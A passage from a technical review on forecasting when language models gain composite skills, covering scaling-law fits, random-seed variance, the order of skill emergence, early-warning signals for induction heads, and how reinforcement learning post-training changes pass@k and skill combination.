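where L is a model's pretraining loss, B the floor and A the slope. E is the loss at which accuracy begins to rise, which is earlier than an emergence point defined by a threshold such as 50%. They then fitted how E depends on the number D of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Finally, they reduced D to the handful of examples that a normal test prompt contains. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

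They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tasks. They then removed the later checkpoints from the fit to find out how early they could have made the forecast.

| Task | How far ahead the forecast worked, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
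| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

This is progress on a problem that ordinary curve fitting can't solve, but the standard for success was generous. In a separate test on Llama 2, the researchers equated a 0.15 drop in loss with growth from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. By that measure, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a nearly threefold increase in model size, which is more than the reach on two of the tasks. Many of the actual errors were much smaller. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded, which suggests that noise affected the measured reach.

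The Llama 2 test used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the largest model solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that progress would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast, because Meta had not trained a Llama 2 model of that size.

Fine-tuning may also make forecasts for composite tasks misleading. Yao's models learned to combine facts only after seeing enough examples of combined questions, so fine-tuning on a composite task could teach a combination that ordinary pretraining text would never teach. The fitted curve would then predict a date for an ability that never appears. Snell and colleagues warn that their method may work less well when a task requires many skills.

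### Looking for movement beneath a flat average

A flat average can also hide opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models and sorted each task's questions by how well the weaker models did on them. They scored the probability each model gave to the right option, which can change while accuracy stays flat. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out until performance on the easy questions began its second rise, and overall accuracy then climbed quickly.

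One hard question asks where heat does not flow. Small models tended to overlook the "not" and favoured an answer that would be right without it. They were using one skill the question requires but missing another, like the models that capitalized words but did not swap them.

To make a forecast, Wu and Lo divided the questions into three groups by difficulty and fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest groups, using only models below the point where accuracy takes off. They averaged the two curves, converted the result to accuracy, and tested the method on MMLU, arithmetic and questions in Persian. On MMLU, the forecast extended over roughly a thirtyfold range of compute and predicted the rise in accuracy, which an ordinary logistic fit missed. On arithmetic, the logistic fit did fairly well but missed the acceleration. The average was more accurate than the separate curves. On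 MMLU, the forecast was too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones, so the errors partly cancelled out.

This evidence is weaker than a forecast made in advance. The researchers identified the take-off point from the results of the larger models, which a forecaster would not have. They also chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the patterns. For easy questions they used a polynomial with a fifth-power term, which can rise or fall very steeply outside the range of the data.

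A newer approach gives a model an expert's worked solution and measures how well the model predicts each token. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, reasoned that a model unable to solve a problem may still recognize the right steps. They combined measures such as how often the expert's next token was the model's first choice, with more weight on rare tokens. In forecasts over an 18-fold range of compute within training runs, their method had about half the error of existing methods.

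Measuring how well a model predicts each step of an expert's solution is promising for tasks where models still score near zero, but it could miss failures to combine skills. The model always sees the expert's earlier steps, so it never has to produce an intermediate result and then use it. A model could predict every step well and still fail the whole problem, particularly if it has to answer without written reasoning.

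### How often a regular trend exists

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, which had related accuracy to loss, to see how often tasks follow a simple trend. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to follow a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to tell.

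The tasks outside the 39% may still be possible to forecast. A sudden jump may follow an S-curve, as it did for Ruan's models, and more test questions would reduce the noise. The tasks were also not a random sample of what people want models to do. But the figure is a useful correction to studies that report small errors on a dozen popular tests, because forecasters don't know in advance whether a new task will be predictable.

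Small changes in set-up made a large difference to the results. To compare models trained on different data, researchers must measure their loss on some common text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama dataset seemed to improve sooner than those trained on C4 when researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on code. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one study but improved steadily in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

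These findings are compatible with the single curves in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which kept the set-up constant, because a trend can be regular within one set-up and still not hold in another. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise forecasters to check for a trend in their own models instead of relying on a published one.

### Different results from the same recipe

Most studies train one model of each size, so they can't show how much of the result is due to chance. The addition models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, whose results fell into two clusters, show how large the effect of chance can be. The researchers trained 200 models of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, changing only the random seed. Different choices of seed could produce either a sudden jump or a steady improvement as models got larger.

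Suppose a successful run scores 95% and a failed one 5%. The table shows how the average changes as successes become more common.

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average accuracy | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| Large | 80% | 77% | 95% |

Average accuracy rises steadily with model size, while the most common result jumps from 5% to 95%. At the medium size, no run scores within 35 points of the average. A forecast of 41% would predict the average over many runs well, but a developer who trains one model will get either 5% or 95%. The forecast should instead give the chance of success and the accuracy of a successful run.

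The real experiments showed a similar pattern. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly changed gradually, except where success first became possible, at three layers or a width of two attention heads. Some runs could do the task at these sizes, well before most runs could. A developer who trains one model of each size could easily miss this. If the chances of success at three sizes are 10%, 20% and 30%, all three runs will fail about half the time.

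As models get larger, their average accuracy across runs can fall even while the successful runs improve. This happened on a counting task over part of the range of model widths, because fewer runs succeeded as width increased. A forecaster who saw only the average might conclude that larger models were losing the skill.

It is less clear how much this variation affects large models, because nobody trains hundreds of them. The researchers approximated doing so by resetting the last layers of Qwen2.5 models and training each one further with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the new training text was exam questions, the versions with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One group failed to answer in the required format and scored near 0%, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The versions with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around 25% or higher. Larger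 models may therefore be more consistent on a given task, but the variation could reappear on tasks they are only just able to do.

### Learning the shape of the curve from other runs

If tasks follow many different curves, a forecaster can train a neural network to learn their shapes. Hu and colleagues built such a network, with 19.5 million parameters, to predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. They trained it on the accuracy histories of 144 runs. Its input also includes the probabilities that the model being forecast gave to 256,000 individual tokens.

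The neural network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss. About 90% of the improvement came from using a network trained on past accuracies, and the rest came from the token probabilities. The network also worked on model families it had not seen, including one with a different design, and on 13 tasks left out of its training. Given two training runs, it correctly predicted which would end with the higher accuracy 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the logistic curves.

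The low average error partly reflects how little some scores changed. On MMLU, always predicting the average from earlier runs gave an error of 3.9 points, so the network's 2.0 was a modest improvement. On HellaSwag, the network made a much larger improvement, reducing the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. The network needs the start of a run to make a prediction, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run but can't predict a large model's scores before training starts.

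### Applying these methods to composite tasks

None of these studies compared accuracy on a composite task with accuracy on its parts as models grew. The table shows the closest each came.

| Method | Closest tasks to a composite test |
|---|---|
| Direct fit | Arithmetic word problems and short programs |
| Two-stage fit | Mostly multiple-choice questions, with no clear composite task |
| Prediction from other test scores | Arithmetic and agent tasks |
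| Fits to repeated written attempts | Arithmetic word problems and competition mathematics |
| Fine-tuning small models | Arithmetic word problems, and programming with no way to check the forecast |
| Splitting questions by difficulty | Arithmetic |
| Scoring expert solutions | Competition mathematics and programming, when ranking finished models |
| Comparing random seeds | Adding numbers longer than any in training |
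| Neural network trained on past runs | Classification questions only |

Forecasters can often predict how well models will solve word problems and write programs, which is encouraging because both tasks require several skills. But models may have seen many similar combinations of skills in training. Only the study of random seeds deliberately tested models outside the range of their training examples, and it found performance hardest to predict.

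Krajewski's formula suggests a simple way to fill this gap. Suppose the product rule holds and a task has k components, all of which follow the formula with the same constants. The composite accuracy is then Q^k, and

−ln(Q^k) = k · A / C^α

This is the same curve with a larger constant, so a composite task with k components takes k^(1/α) times as much compute as a single component to reach any given accuracy. With α = 0.3, two components take about 10 times as much compute and four take about 100 times as much.

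| Compute | One component | Two components | Four components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 10× | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 100× | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000× | 92% | 84% | 71% |

A forecaster could fit curves to the component scores, calculate how far the composite task should lag behind them, and compare that with the lag observed in several small models. If the observed lag is a constant factor, even one larger than expected, the forecaster can extend both curves together. If the lag keeps growing, improvements in the component skills are not making the models better at combining them, and the forecaster needs to forecast the composite task separately.

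## Forecasting order and timing within a training run

Once training has started, the developer of a large model can also use its checkpoints as evidence. If models learn skills in a regular order, the developer may be able to predict the next skill from those already learned. If a measurable change inside the model precedes a skill, it may also help the developer predict when the model will learn that skill.

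### The order in which skills emerge

Liu and colleagues designed 91 tasks to test whether such an order exists. Fifty-three are simple, such as copying a string, putting a verb into its "-ing" form or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chain simple operations, so the right response to "hola" might be "HELLO" or "olleh". They tested ten models from four openly released families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) at checkpoints from up to the first trillion tokens of training. The families differ in their training data, and one of the LLM360 models was trained largely on code.

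The models reached 80% accuracy on tasks in a similar order. Across the 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between these orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models typically learned copying and simple questions about pronouns first, then changing between capital and small letters, then word endings, then translation. They learned multistep arithmetic and most of the composite tasks late or not at all. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for individual tokens. Models learned to predict tokens of general language first, then tokens in reasoning-heavy text, then tokens of code, even though all the text was mixed together.

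A correlation of 0.81 describes the broad order much better than the order of neighbouring tasks. A forecaster who ranked ten tasks but swapped the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on would still get a rank correlation of 0.94. At 0.81, two models typically agree on about four in five pairs of tasks. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that copying will come before translation, but not that French will come before Spanish. Tasks that a model never learned also shared last place in its ranking, so some of the agreement is about which tasks were too hard. The ranking also doesn't show when in training a model will learn each task.

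### Composite tasks that came before their parts

If a composite task requires its components, it should emerge no earlier than they do. This was true in 54 of 76 cases (71%), well above the one third expected if a composite and its two components emerged in random order. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in 3 it emerged before both. The count of 54 may be slightly too high because checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so a composite that emerged soon before its component could appear at the same checkpoint and be counted as in order.

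All three cases in which the composite came before both components involve finding a first letter, probably because the test of that component was harder than the step the composite needed. The component test asked for the first letter of a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite tasks asked for the first letter of a single word, for instance in lower case.

Some composite tasks also allow a shortcut. One asks for the last letter of a reversed word, which is the original word's first letter, so a model can answer without being able to reverse anything. These exceptions are therefore weak evidence that models learn a whole before its parts. They more strongly support measuring each component in exactly the form the composite task uses.

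If a model still lacks one of the component skills, the composite skill is probably some way off. Once the model has every component, the composite may appear soon or may never appear, as with the facts that Karmim's models had learned but could not combine.

### Whether changed early training alters the order

Liu's models differed in many ways. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, changed only the start of training. They trained four models with 254 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Three first received about 2.6 billion tokens of artificial data: steps in formal logical proofs for one, sequences of matching brackets for another, and simple algorithms such as sorting for the third. The researchers then used 17 of Liu's tasks, keeping those on which at least one model reached 80% accuracy.

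Starting with logic made the model learn the skills much sooner. It reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of web text than the model trained on web text alone, and it finished at 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the web-only model. The final losses of the two models differed by only about 0.01. The model that started with brackets ended with the same loss as the logic model, but its average accuracy was 80.3%. A forecast based on the loss would have missed most of these differences.

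The results show that early training can shift the timing of skills considerably, but not whether it also changes their order. The rank correlation between the standard model and the one that started with logic was 0.80, about the same as between Liu's models. Across all six pairs of models, the correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. But each correlation covers only 10 to 15 tasks, and with 14 tasks, a measured value of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.95. Cheng and colleagues also trained each model to 100 billion tokens only once, so we don't know how closely two standard models with different random seeds would agree.

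The list of 17 tasks fits the explanation of the first-letter exceptions, because it includes four composites that a model can answer by giving a word's first letter but omits the simple task of finding the first letter of a sentence.

Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, tested whether the order in which a small model practices skills is useful for training a large one. They gave a 70-million-parameter model the most practice on whichever skill was furthest below its target, and recorded the order in which the focus moved between skills. A 12-billion-parameter model first had three rounds of evenly divided practice, which showed where in that order it should start, and then followed the order from there. It reached every target in all eight runs, using 39% fewer tokens in total than with evenly divided practice throughout.

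In a similar test with exam questions, most of the saving disappeared when the researchers reversed the sequence or kept its overall proportions but not its order. This was targeted practice on a few skills, not ordinary pretraining, and the average saving per run is uncertain (95% interval 5% to 51%). Still, the result suggests that the order in which skills hold a model back can carry over to a model about 170 times as large.

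### Predicting a composite task's learning curve

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict how accuracy on a composite task changes throughout training. Their method uses function vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarize a model's internal state just before it answers a particular type of question. To calculate one, they gave the model prompts containing solved examples, kept the ones it answered correctly, and averaged its internal state at the last token before the answer.

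They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve from the others. Each remaining task received a weight, calculated from how similar the function vectors were. The predicted accuracy after t tokens is a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at the same point:

a(t) = w₁ · a₁(t) + w₂ · a₂(t) + …

Suppose two similar tasks have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the model scores 60% and 20% on them after 200 billion tokens. The predicted accuracy on the composite task at that point is 48%. The table shows the results for 26 composite tasks, averaged over nine models, with the range across models in brackets.

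| Tasks used for the prediction | R² | Average error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All other tasks | 0.75 (0.68 to 0.84) | 10.5 points (7 to 20) |
| Simple tasks only | 0.69 (0.49 to 0.86) | 24 points (19 to 32) |

R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves. It measures whether they have the same shape, so a prediction that is always 20 points too low can still have an R² of 1. The average error matters more for forecasting when accuracy will pass a threshold, and it more than doubled when the researchers used only simple tasks. In two of the nine models, R² rose slightly even though the error grew.

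Composite tasks therefore share something that their components lack. This is further evidence that a forecaster can't rely on component accuracy alone, as the product rule does. But some of the composites are nearly identical. The prediction for translating French into English and capitalizing the result had an R² of 0.99 and an average error of under 2 points, but the other tasks included the same translation in lower case.

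The method does not predict accuracy ahead of time, because its prediction for 400 billion tokens uses the other tasks' accuracies at 400 billion tokens. It also requires correct answers to the composite task itself. The researchers built function vectors only from correct answers, so a model that always fails the task has no function vector for it. They also smoothed each curve over neighbouring checkpoints, so each prediction includes a little information from later in training.

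The test also could not reveal false alarms, because the researchers dropped tasks whose accuracy barely changed. Most of these required the model to reverse a word, and accuracy on them stayed near zero throughout. The dropped tasks are the ones where a forecaster would most need to know that the skill would not develop.

This method interpolates between tasks, but it can still help a developer estimate a test result without running the test at every checkpoint. Liu and colleagues also suggest using the regular order to check whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. To forecast forward, a developer could take the weights from an earlier model and extrapolate the other tasks' curves in the new one. Errors in that extrapolation would add to the existing error of 10 points.

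### Predicting induction before training starts

Forecasts of timing have gone furthest for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. They trained small models on web text with different batch sizes (the number of text segments that the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters) and different segment lengths. Induction heads began to form after about

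U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

training steps, where B is the batch size and C the number of tokens in each segment. With 16 segments of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 segments of the same length, it gives about 780 steps, but these contain about 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring induction forward in steps but delay it in tokens.

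The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and the number of parameters made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was 0.986, though a high correlation is easier to achieve when the number of tokens per step varies as widely as it did here, from 500 to 2 million. The formula also assumes that induction helps predict the training text. Induction heads never formed in models trained on segments of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain little repetition.

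A developer can use the formula before training, but it gives the same prediction for every run with the same batch size and segment length. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random seeds, and induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. A prediction at the midpoint of that range would need a margin of 875 steps on either side to cover all 30 runs.

### Why one signal gives a warning and another does not

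Howe's forecasts for individual runs depend on how induction works. Suppose the text contained "A B" earlier and the model has just read "A" again. To predict "B", the model needs an early layer to record, at the position of "B", that the preceding token was "A". A later layer can then search for a token with that record and copy it. Recording the preceding token requires an attention head that looks at it, so this head should form before induction does.

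The models had two layers and learned an artificial language in which each token influences the next. The text repeated earlier passages at varying distances, so a model could not succeed by always copying from a fixed distance back. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer gave at least 10% of its attention to the preceding token. The median lead of 975 steps was about 15% of the training time. Howe used half of the runs to set an interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the outcome in all 15 other runs. The interval's width was about a sixth of the full range of emergence times, so the forecast was informative as well as reliable.

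The alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, and almost perfectly, because runs that learned induction early also had an early drop in loss. But it gave only 50 steps of warning, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late. The loss drops sharply only as a model learns to copy repeated passages, so the drop is a result of the ability rather than an advance sign of it. Howe also chose the best loss threshold after seeing the results, which made the comparison as favourable as possible to this alarm.

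Howe had planned to compare the alarms by rank correlation alone, and on that measure they tied. Evaluations of forecasting methods should therefore report lead time as well as correlation. Early progress on the task also could not replace measurements taken inside the model. Prediction accuracy on repeated text improved slightly before the sudden rise, but the timing of that improvement was unrelated to when induction emerged (a rank correlation of −0.03).

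### A language that causes false alarms

Besides the ten runs on text without repetition, Howe trained five models with only one layer, which is too few for induction. The alarm did not go off in any of the 15 runs. Howe had expected it to go off in the runs without repetition, thinking that the first-layer head would form anyway. But in this simple language, the current token alone was enough to predict the next one, so attending to the previous token did not improve the model's predictions.

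Howe built a language to make the alarm fail. Its next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so the first-layer head is useful even without induction. In all ten runs where induction could not form, the alarm went off falsely between steps 650 and 4,400.

Also requiring early improvement on repeated text at the same test removed these false alarms. Used alone, that improvement caused some brief false alarms too. In ten runs where induction formed, the two signals together ranked the emergence times perfectly and gave a median of 1,900 steps of warning. Howe had fixed the combined rule before the experiment, which makes the result more convincing than if the rule had been chosen afterwards.

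With the rule suited to each language, the experiments produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That is a large sample for this field, but a rule with a true false alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of producing no false alarms in that many runs.

### From a fixed delay to a proportional one

The forecast that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm had also held in new runs with a wider model and with a different artificial language. Those changes happened to leave the speed of learning about the same. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the parameters, the delay between alarm and induction became 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

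The delay was more regular as a proportion of the run. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84% of the way to the emergence of induction, so multiplying the alarm's step by 1.19 gives a forecast of when induction will emerge. Howe found this pattern after the fact, then fixed an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's step and tested it on five runs with a new learning rate. Induction emerged within the interval in all five. The table applies both rules to two invented alarms, using Howe's typical delays.

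| | Original settings | Half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Step 5,500 | Step 12,000 |
| Induction at the typical delay | Step 6,475 | Step 14,200 |
| Forecast with a fixed delay | 6,325 to 6,625 | 12,825 to 13,125 |
| Forecast with a proportional delay | 6,105 to 7,480 | 13,320 to 16,320 |

The fixed rule misses by more than 1,000 steps at the lower learning rate. The proportional rule works in both cases, but its interval at the original settings is 1,375 steps wide, almost as wide as the full range of emergence times in the 30 runs. If the settings are known to stay the same, the fixed rule gives a much more precise forecast. The five new runs all had multipliers between 1.16 and 1.23, so a narrower proportional interval may be possible, but five runs are too few to set one.

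Howe also studied 466 runs of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. A rule that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning with few false alarms under the usual training procedure, but far less warning when Howe constrained the size of the network's parameters. On another set of tasks, no rule could keep false alarms to 5%. Networks that never generalized showed stronger signs of progress than successful ones did before generalizing.

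### What separates these models from frontier runs

Checkpoints of public language models support the order but not the timing. In OLMo-2, an attention head in an early layer was attending to the preceding token after 1 billion tokens, when induction was still absent. The next checkpoint that Howe tested, at 21 billion tokens, had both, so the lead could be anything up to 20 billion tokens. Five sets of Pythia models all acquired induction by about the same checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues would predict this, because the models shared a batch size and segment length, but it leaves no differences in timing between runs for an alarm to forecast.

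The smallest Pythia model later lost much of the ability, with its induction score falling from 0.93 to 0.36. A forecast should therefore specify whether a skill has to last until the end of training.

Most skills have no known precursor, which is the largest obstacle to forecasting them. But researchers already understood how induction works when Howe tried to predict it. For two-hop questions, an obvious candidate is a representation of the person or thing that links the two hops. Khandelwal and Pavlick could not find one on some tasks, even when the model answered correctly, and Johnston and colleagues found no clear sign of one in their models.

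Frontier developers also can't repeat their largest runs. Howe's experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, so training dozens of models with different seeds was easy. A developer with one large run can't directly measure how much emergence times vary or how often an alarm is false. Howe suggests that laboratories build collections of runs in which a skill can't form, either by removing the text that models learn it from or by changing the model's design. Removing the text would be much harder for most composite tasks than for induction, because nobody can reliably find every passage in a web corpus that involves a particular combination of skills.

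Small models that learn invented facts, like Yao's and Karmim's, would be good for trying this on composite tasks, because researchers can control whether the training text teaches the combination. They could train 30 models with two-hop examples and 30 without, and look for an internal change that consistently precedes success in the first group and never appears in the second. They would then need further runs that make that change useful for some other purpose, as Howe's second language did for attention to the preceding token.

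## How post-training and written reasoning change the forecast

Most of the forecasts so far are for models that have only been pretrained. Before releasing a product, a developer also does post-training, which is any later training, such as supervised fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning. The product can usually write out its reasoning, and users can ask it to try again. All of this can move an emergence point. For example, the models that struggled with the birth-year puzzles in *Physics of Language Models* had no post-training and had to answer immediately, so their scores are a poor guide to what a product built on them could do.

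### What written steps change

Writing out the reasoning turns a composite task into a series of easier ones, as the two-hop tests showed, but the model still has to get every step right. By the product rule, a model with 99% accuracy on each step completes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90% of 100-step tasks.

A forecast for written reasoning therefore depends heavily on the error rate per step, which a tester can measure in models that still fail the whole task. The product rule is more plausible here than for immediate answers, but it still assumes that the model chooses the right steps. Models that can perform every step often choose the wrong ones, and reinforcement learning can sometimes correct this.

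### Rare solutions and pass@k

In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A solution that the model rarely found before training can become its usual one.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, measures how often a model finds such solutions. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

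pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the chance p of solving a problem in one attempt is 2%, the model has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts and a 73% chance in 64. On a test, pass@k is the average chance of solving a problem within k attempts, taken over all the problems, so which of two models scores higher can depend on k.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves two of them half the time and six of them 2% of the time, and never solves the other two. Afterwards, it solves two of them 95% of the time and four of them 60% of the time, and never solves the other four.

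| Attempts (k) | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 43% |
| 8 | 29% | 60% |
| 64 | 64% | 60% |
| 256 | 80% | 60% |

Training made the model almost four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the model could no longer solve two problems that it had previously solved when given enough attempts. Users who can easily check answers, for instance by running a program against tests, can benefit from the higher figures for many attempts. Other users get roughly the single-attempt accuracy in the first row.

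The same formula shows when reinforcement learning will have successes to learn from. A common method, GRPO, compares a group of attempts at the same problem and favours those that did better than the group's average, so it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. In groups of eight, about 8% contain a success if each attempt has a p = 1% chance of succeeding, but only about one in 12,500 does if p = 0.001%.

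### Evidence that training amplifies existing solutions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Their main tests compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva problem set, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

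In a separate experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while pass@256 fell. Six versions of the training method gave similar results, and each left the trained model's single-attempt score more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256.

Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the original models' success over many attempts, at least on GSM8K. The researchers read the written solutions to the hardest problems, including 25 GSM8K questions that the original model solved occasionally but with accuracy below 5%. For 24 of those questions, at least one solution was sound.

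This is good evidence that a model's pass@k before reinforcement learning can help forecast its accuracy afterwards, but weaker evidence for a permanent upper limit. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training could overcome the limit, and they found that another kind of post-training did. A model trained on written solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its original version at every k they tested. A forecast of performance after post-training is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of post-training.

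### Evidence that training can teach combination

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which the model knew the components but combined them poorly. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters first learned to apply each function alone, with written reasoning. The researchers then trained copies of it in different ways and tested them on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage of training.

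| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The first model was about 90% accurate on single functions, so the product rule would predict 81% for pairs and 73% for sets of three. It had learned the functions and could write out its steps, but it still failed to combine them. Reinforcement learning on pairs improved accuracy even on larger sets that were not part of that training stage, from 1% to about 15% for sets of four.

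The reasons for failure also changed. On three-function problems, more than half of the answers from each of the weaker models ignored the combination, for instance by analysing only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining failures came from applying a single function wrongly. Component accuracy then becomes much more useful for predicting further progress, because it is now the model's main limitation.

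On hard problems with five functions, the advantage of a model trained on both single functions and pairs grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On the easier problems, the advantage shrank with more attempts, as in Yue's experiments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found only amplification because they used tasks on which the original models already had high pass@k.

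The skill also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic arithmetic for the puzzle solved about 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, with none on Countdown, raised this to 35%. A model without the arithmetic training failed completely. Both tasks are artificial, so the size of the effect may be very different for ordinary work.

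### When successful attempts are within reach

Other experiments suggest that the results of reinforcement learning depend on both the model's earlier training and the practice problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often scored above 69% on those skills, but almost always failed when a problem needed two of them. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by contrast, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to write programs for unseen combinations of skills, improving from near zero to 60–70% on several of them. Its success on the training problems rose sharply near step 200 of 300, so a developer who stopped at step 150 would have missed the jump.

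Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where reinforcement learning on combinations failed too. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model could solve single arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. They trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, in which each answer fed into the next. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included some two-problem chains, but otherwise not at all.

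They note the tension with Yuan's result. A likely explanation is that Yuan's model already solved some pairs before reinforcement learning, so some of its attempts earned a reward. A model that starts with chains of three to five may never succeed, in which case it has no rewards to learn from.

The same researchers also showed that models with equal starting scores can have very different prospects. They fine-tuned three versions of the model on short problems. One learned to work forwards from the start of a calculation, one to work backwards from the result, and one was trained on both methods. All three scored about 80% on the short problems.

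| Method learned in fine-tuning | Longer problems, before reinforcement learning | Longer problems, after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57% | 58% |
| Backwards only | 25% | 51% |
| Both | 47% | 96% |

The model that knew both methods learned to choose the right one for each problem. A forecaster who ranked the models by their scores on longer problems would have picked the forwards-only model, which hardly improved.

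How pretraining presents the components can also matter. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), a small model learned rules for replacing groups of letters with single letters. The researchers then limited the length of its answers so it couldn't solve the harder problems by writing out one replacement at a time. At the two hardest levels, it solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning that included easier problems, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts because it had learned to merge several replacements into one step.

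This merging depended on seeing consecutive replacements in pretraining. When the text had a similar share of replacements but fewer consecutive ones, the model developed few merged steps. Counting how often each component appeared would not have predicted this difference. Abdulsalam and colleagues found similar merging in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that simplified logical circuits. At four increasing levels of difficulty, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems out of 40 per level within 16 attempts. Its starting version rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 attempts.

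The structure of a task also affects when a model learns it. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked solutions to Countdown during reinforcement learning. Models mastered balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before long nested ones, such as a + (b × (c − d)). Both need three operations, so counting operations alone would not have predicted the order.

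### Measuring components and complete solutions

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) turns these findings into a forecasting method with two measurements. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each component when the tester supplies the correct intermediate result and names the next operation. Qu uses the weakest component's accuracy to summarize the second measurement, since one unreliable step can block the whole solution. The two measurements define three regimes.

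| Regime | Components | Complete solutions | Expected effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
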